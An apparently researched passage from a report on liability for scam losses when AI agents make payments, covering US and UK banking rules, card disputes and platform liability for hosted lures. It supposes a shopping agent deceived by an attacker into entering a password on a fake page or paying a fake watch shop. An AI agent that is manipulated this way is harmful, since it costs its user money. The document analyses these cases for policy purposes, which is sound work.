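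### Unauthorised transfers in the US

US law gives much more protection to people whose money a thief moves than to people who send it themselves. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, a transfer is unauthorised if someone else initiates it without the consumer's authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. This includes transfers a thief makes with login details obtained by deception, according to 2021 guidance from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator.

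If Ruth types her personal bank password into a fake page and a thief empties the account, she loses at most $50 as long as she tells the bank within two business days. Carelessness does not raise that limit, as Herley notes, but waiting longer can, and she can lose everything the thief takes after a 60-day deadline. If a scammer persuades her to make the transfer herself, Regulation E gives her no refund because nobody else initiated it.

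Her employer has less protection. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, explains that state law governs commercial payment orders. If the employer and its bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the employer generally bears the loss, even if nobody at the company authorised the payment.

### Does a payment by a deceived agent count as authorised?

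In the US, the user probably bears the loss if they gave the agent the means to pay and the agent sent the money. Goodwin compares this to giving credentials to a human helper. Under Regulation E, the customer is responsible for that helper's transfers, even those that go beyond the customer's instructions, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Goodwin considers the division of liability between customers and banks largely settled.

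The CBA, an association of consumer banks, however, says it is uncertain how existing rules apply to payments made by agents. The rule about helpers refers to a person, and no regulator has confirmed that software counts as one. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, points out that banks must also correct "incorrect" transfers, which might give customers a separate argument.

Who bears the loss may depend on who makes the transfer, even if the attacker tells the same lie. If the attacker tricks Ruth's agent into typing her password into a fake page and then makes the transfer, it should count as unauthorised, because the attacker initiated it with login details obtained by deception. If the agent makes the transfer itself, Ruth probably bears the loss.

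In the UK, a customer like Ruth, whose agent was deceived, might not qualify for a refund under the rules for either unauthorised payments or authorised payment fraud. A payment is authorised if the customer consented in the agreed way, which could include giving an agent general permission to pay. But the Payment Systems Regulator describes authorised payment fraud as deceiving a consumer into sending money, and here the attacker deceived only the agent. HM Treasury asked in a July 2026 consultation whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability need updating for agents, and had not published its response by mid-November.

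| Who sends the money | Who bears the loss on a personal US bank account | Who bears the loss on a personal UK bank account |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with a stolen password | Mostly the bank, if the customer reports it promptly | Usually the payment firm |
| The deceived user | The user | Usually the sending and receiving firms, up to £85,000 |
| The deceived agent | Probably the user | Unsettled |

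Credit cards offer more protection because a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived without denying that the purchase was authorised. This matters because an agent's purchase may count as authorised under US credit card law too, since that law also accepts "apparent authority", meaning the agent reasonably seemed to have permission. If Ruth's agent paid the fake watch shop by credit card, she would have a good chance of getting her $400 back.

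Chargeflow, which sells help with payment disputes, reports in *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for whatever the agent's provider does. The provider must get the cardholder's consent, follow only the cardholder's criteria and keep an order confirmation available for 120 days. The rules add no separate procedure for disputes about agents. The law firm FBT Gibbons found that as of April 2026 Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents. It also warns that some agents can pay in stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, and that users have no right to have those payments reversed.

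Ruth could also make a claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin expects courts to decide such claims case by case, based on what the user asked for, what the agent understood and what records exist. Its example is an agent that books a flight matching every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. Ruth could similarly argue that her request for a watch implied buying it from a real shop.

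Confirmation steps affect these disputes too. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. Anyone who approves a fraudulent payment without reading it will find it hard to claim that the agent acted alone.

### Should platforms pay?

The argument for making AI and search companies liable is that they can often prevent losses more cheaply than their users, but currently have little financial reason to. The UK results suggest that liability can change behaviour, since the firms with the most to lose reduced fraud the most. The Paypers reports that UK banks have asked for technology companies to share the cost of refunds. The banks have a financial interest in this, but some of Frontier Economics' interviewees also argued that payment firms are not always best placed to stop fraud that begins elsewhere.

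One objection is that people who expect a refund become careless. UK firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, and the regulator sees no sign that customers have become significantly less cautious. But this evidence is limited, because only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of the policy, and a refund can't make people careless if they don't know about it. Firms also told Frontier Economics that the exception for careless customers is hard to use, so the 3% may understate how many customers are careless. In a survey reported by FF News, victims who got their money back said they had become more vigilant, but a more decisive test won't be possible until most people know about the rules.

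Over-blocking is a more serious problem for AI companies. Suppose a company must pay $50,000 for each lure it misses, and an average shared chat is worth $1 to the company and $20 to its readers. The company would save money by deleting any chat with more than a one in 50,000 chance of being a lure. If it also counted the readers' $20, it would delete only chats with more than about a one in 2,400 chance. Making the company liable only for missed lures therefore replaces one externality with another, because readers lose useful chats and the company doesn't pay for that loss. Frontier Economics found that the UK rules had made some legitimate payments slower or harder, but it found little evidence of wider harm.

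Liability can also be hard on small firms. Frontier Economics' presentation of the UK results, *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), shows that annual refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue for most payment firms in the sample, but rose by 2.6% for one. Some interviewees feared that such costs would keep new firms out of the market, but the evaluation found no increase in closures and no fall in new entrants.

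A small AI company could avoid most of the risk by switching off public sharing. Lawmakers could also cap the liability, or apply it only to pages with more than a certain number of views. Attackers might then move to small companies' sites, but a little-known address would be less useful to them.

When an assistant relays a scammer's message, it is often unclear who should pay, because the same false helpline number may also appear on many websites and in search results. A hosted lure has a single host, whose server logs can show who opened the page and when. Lawmakers who want to try platform liability could start with hosted lures, requiring the AI company to pay a capped share of the loss and any search company that sold an advertisement for the page to pay another capped share.
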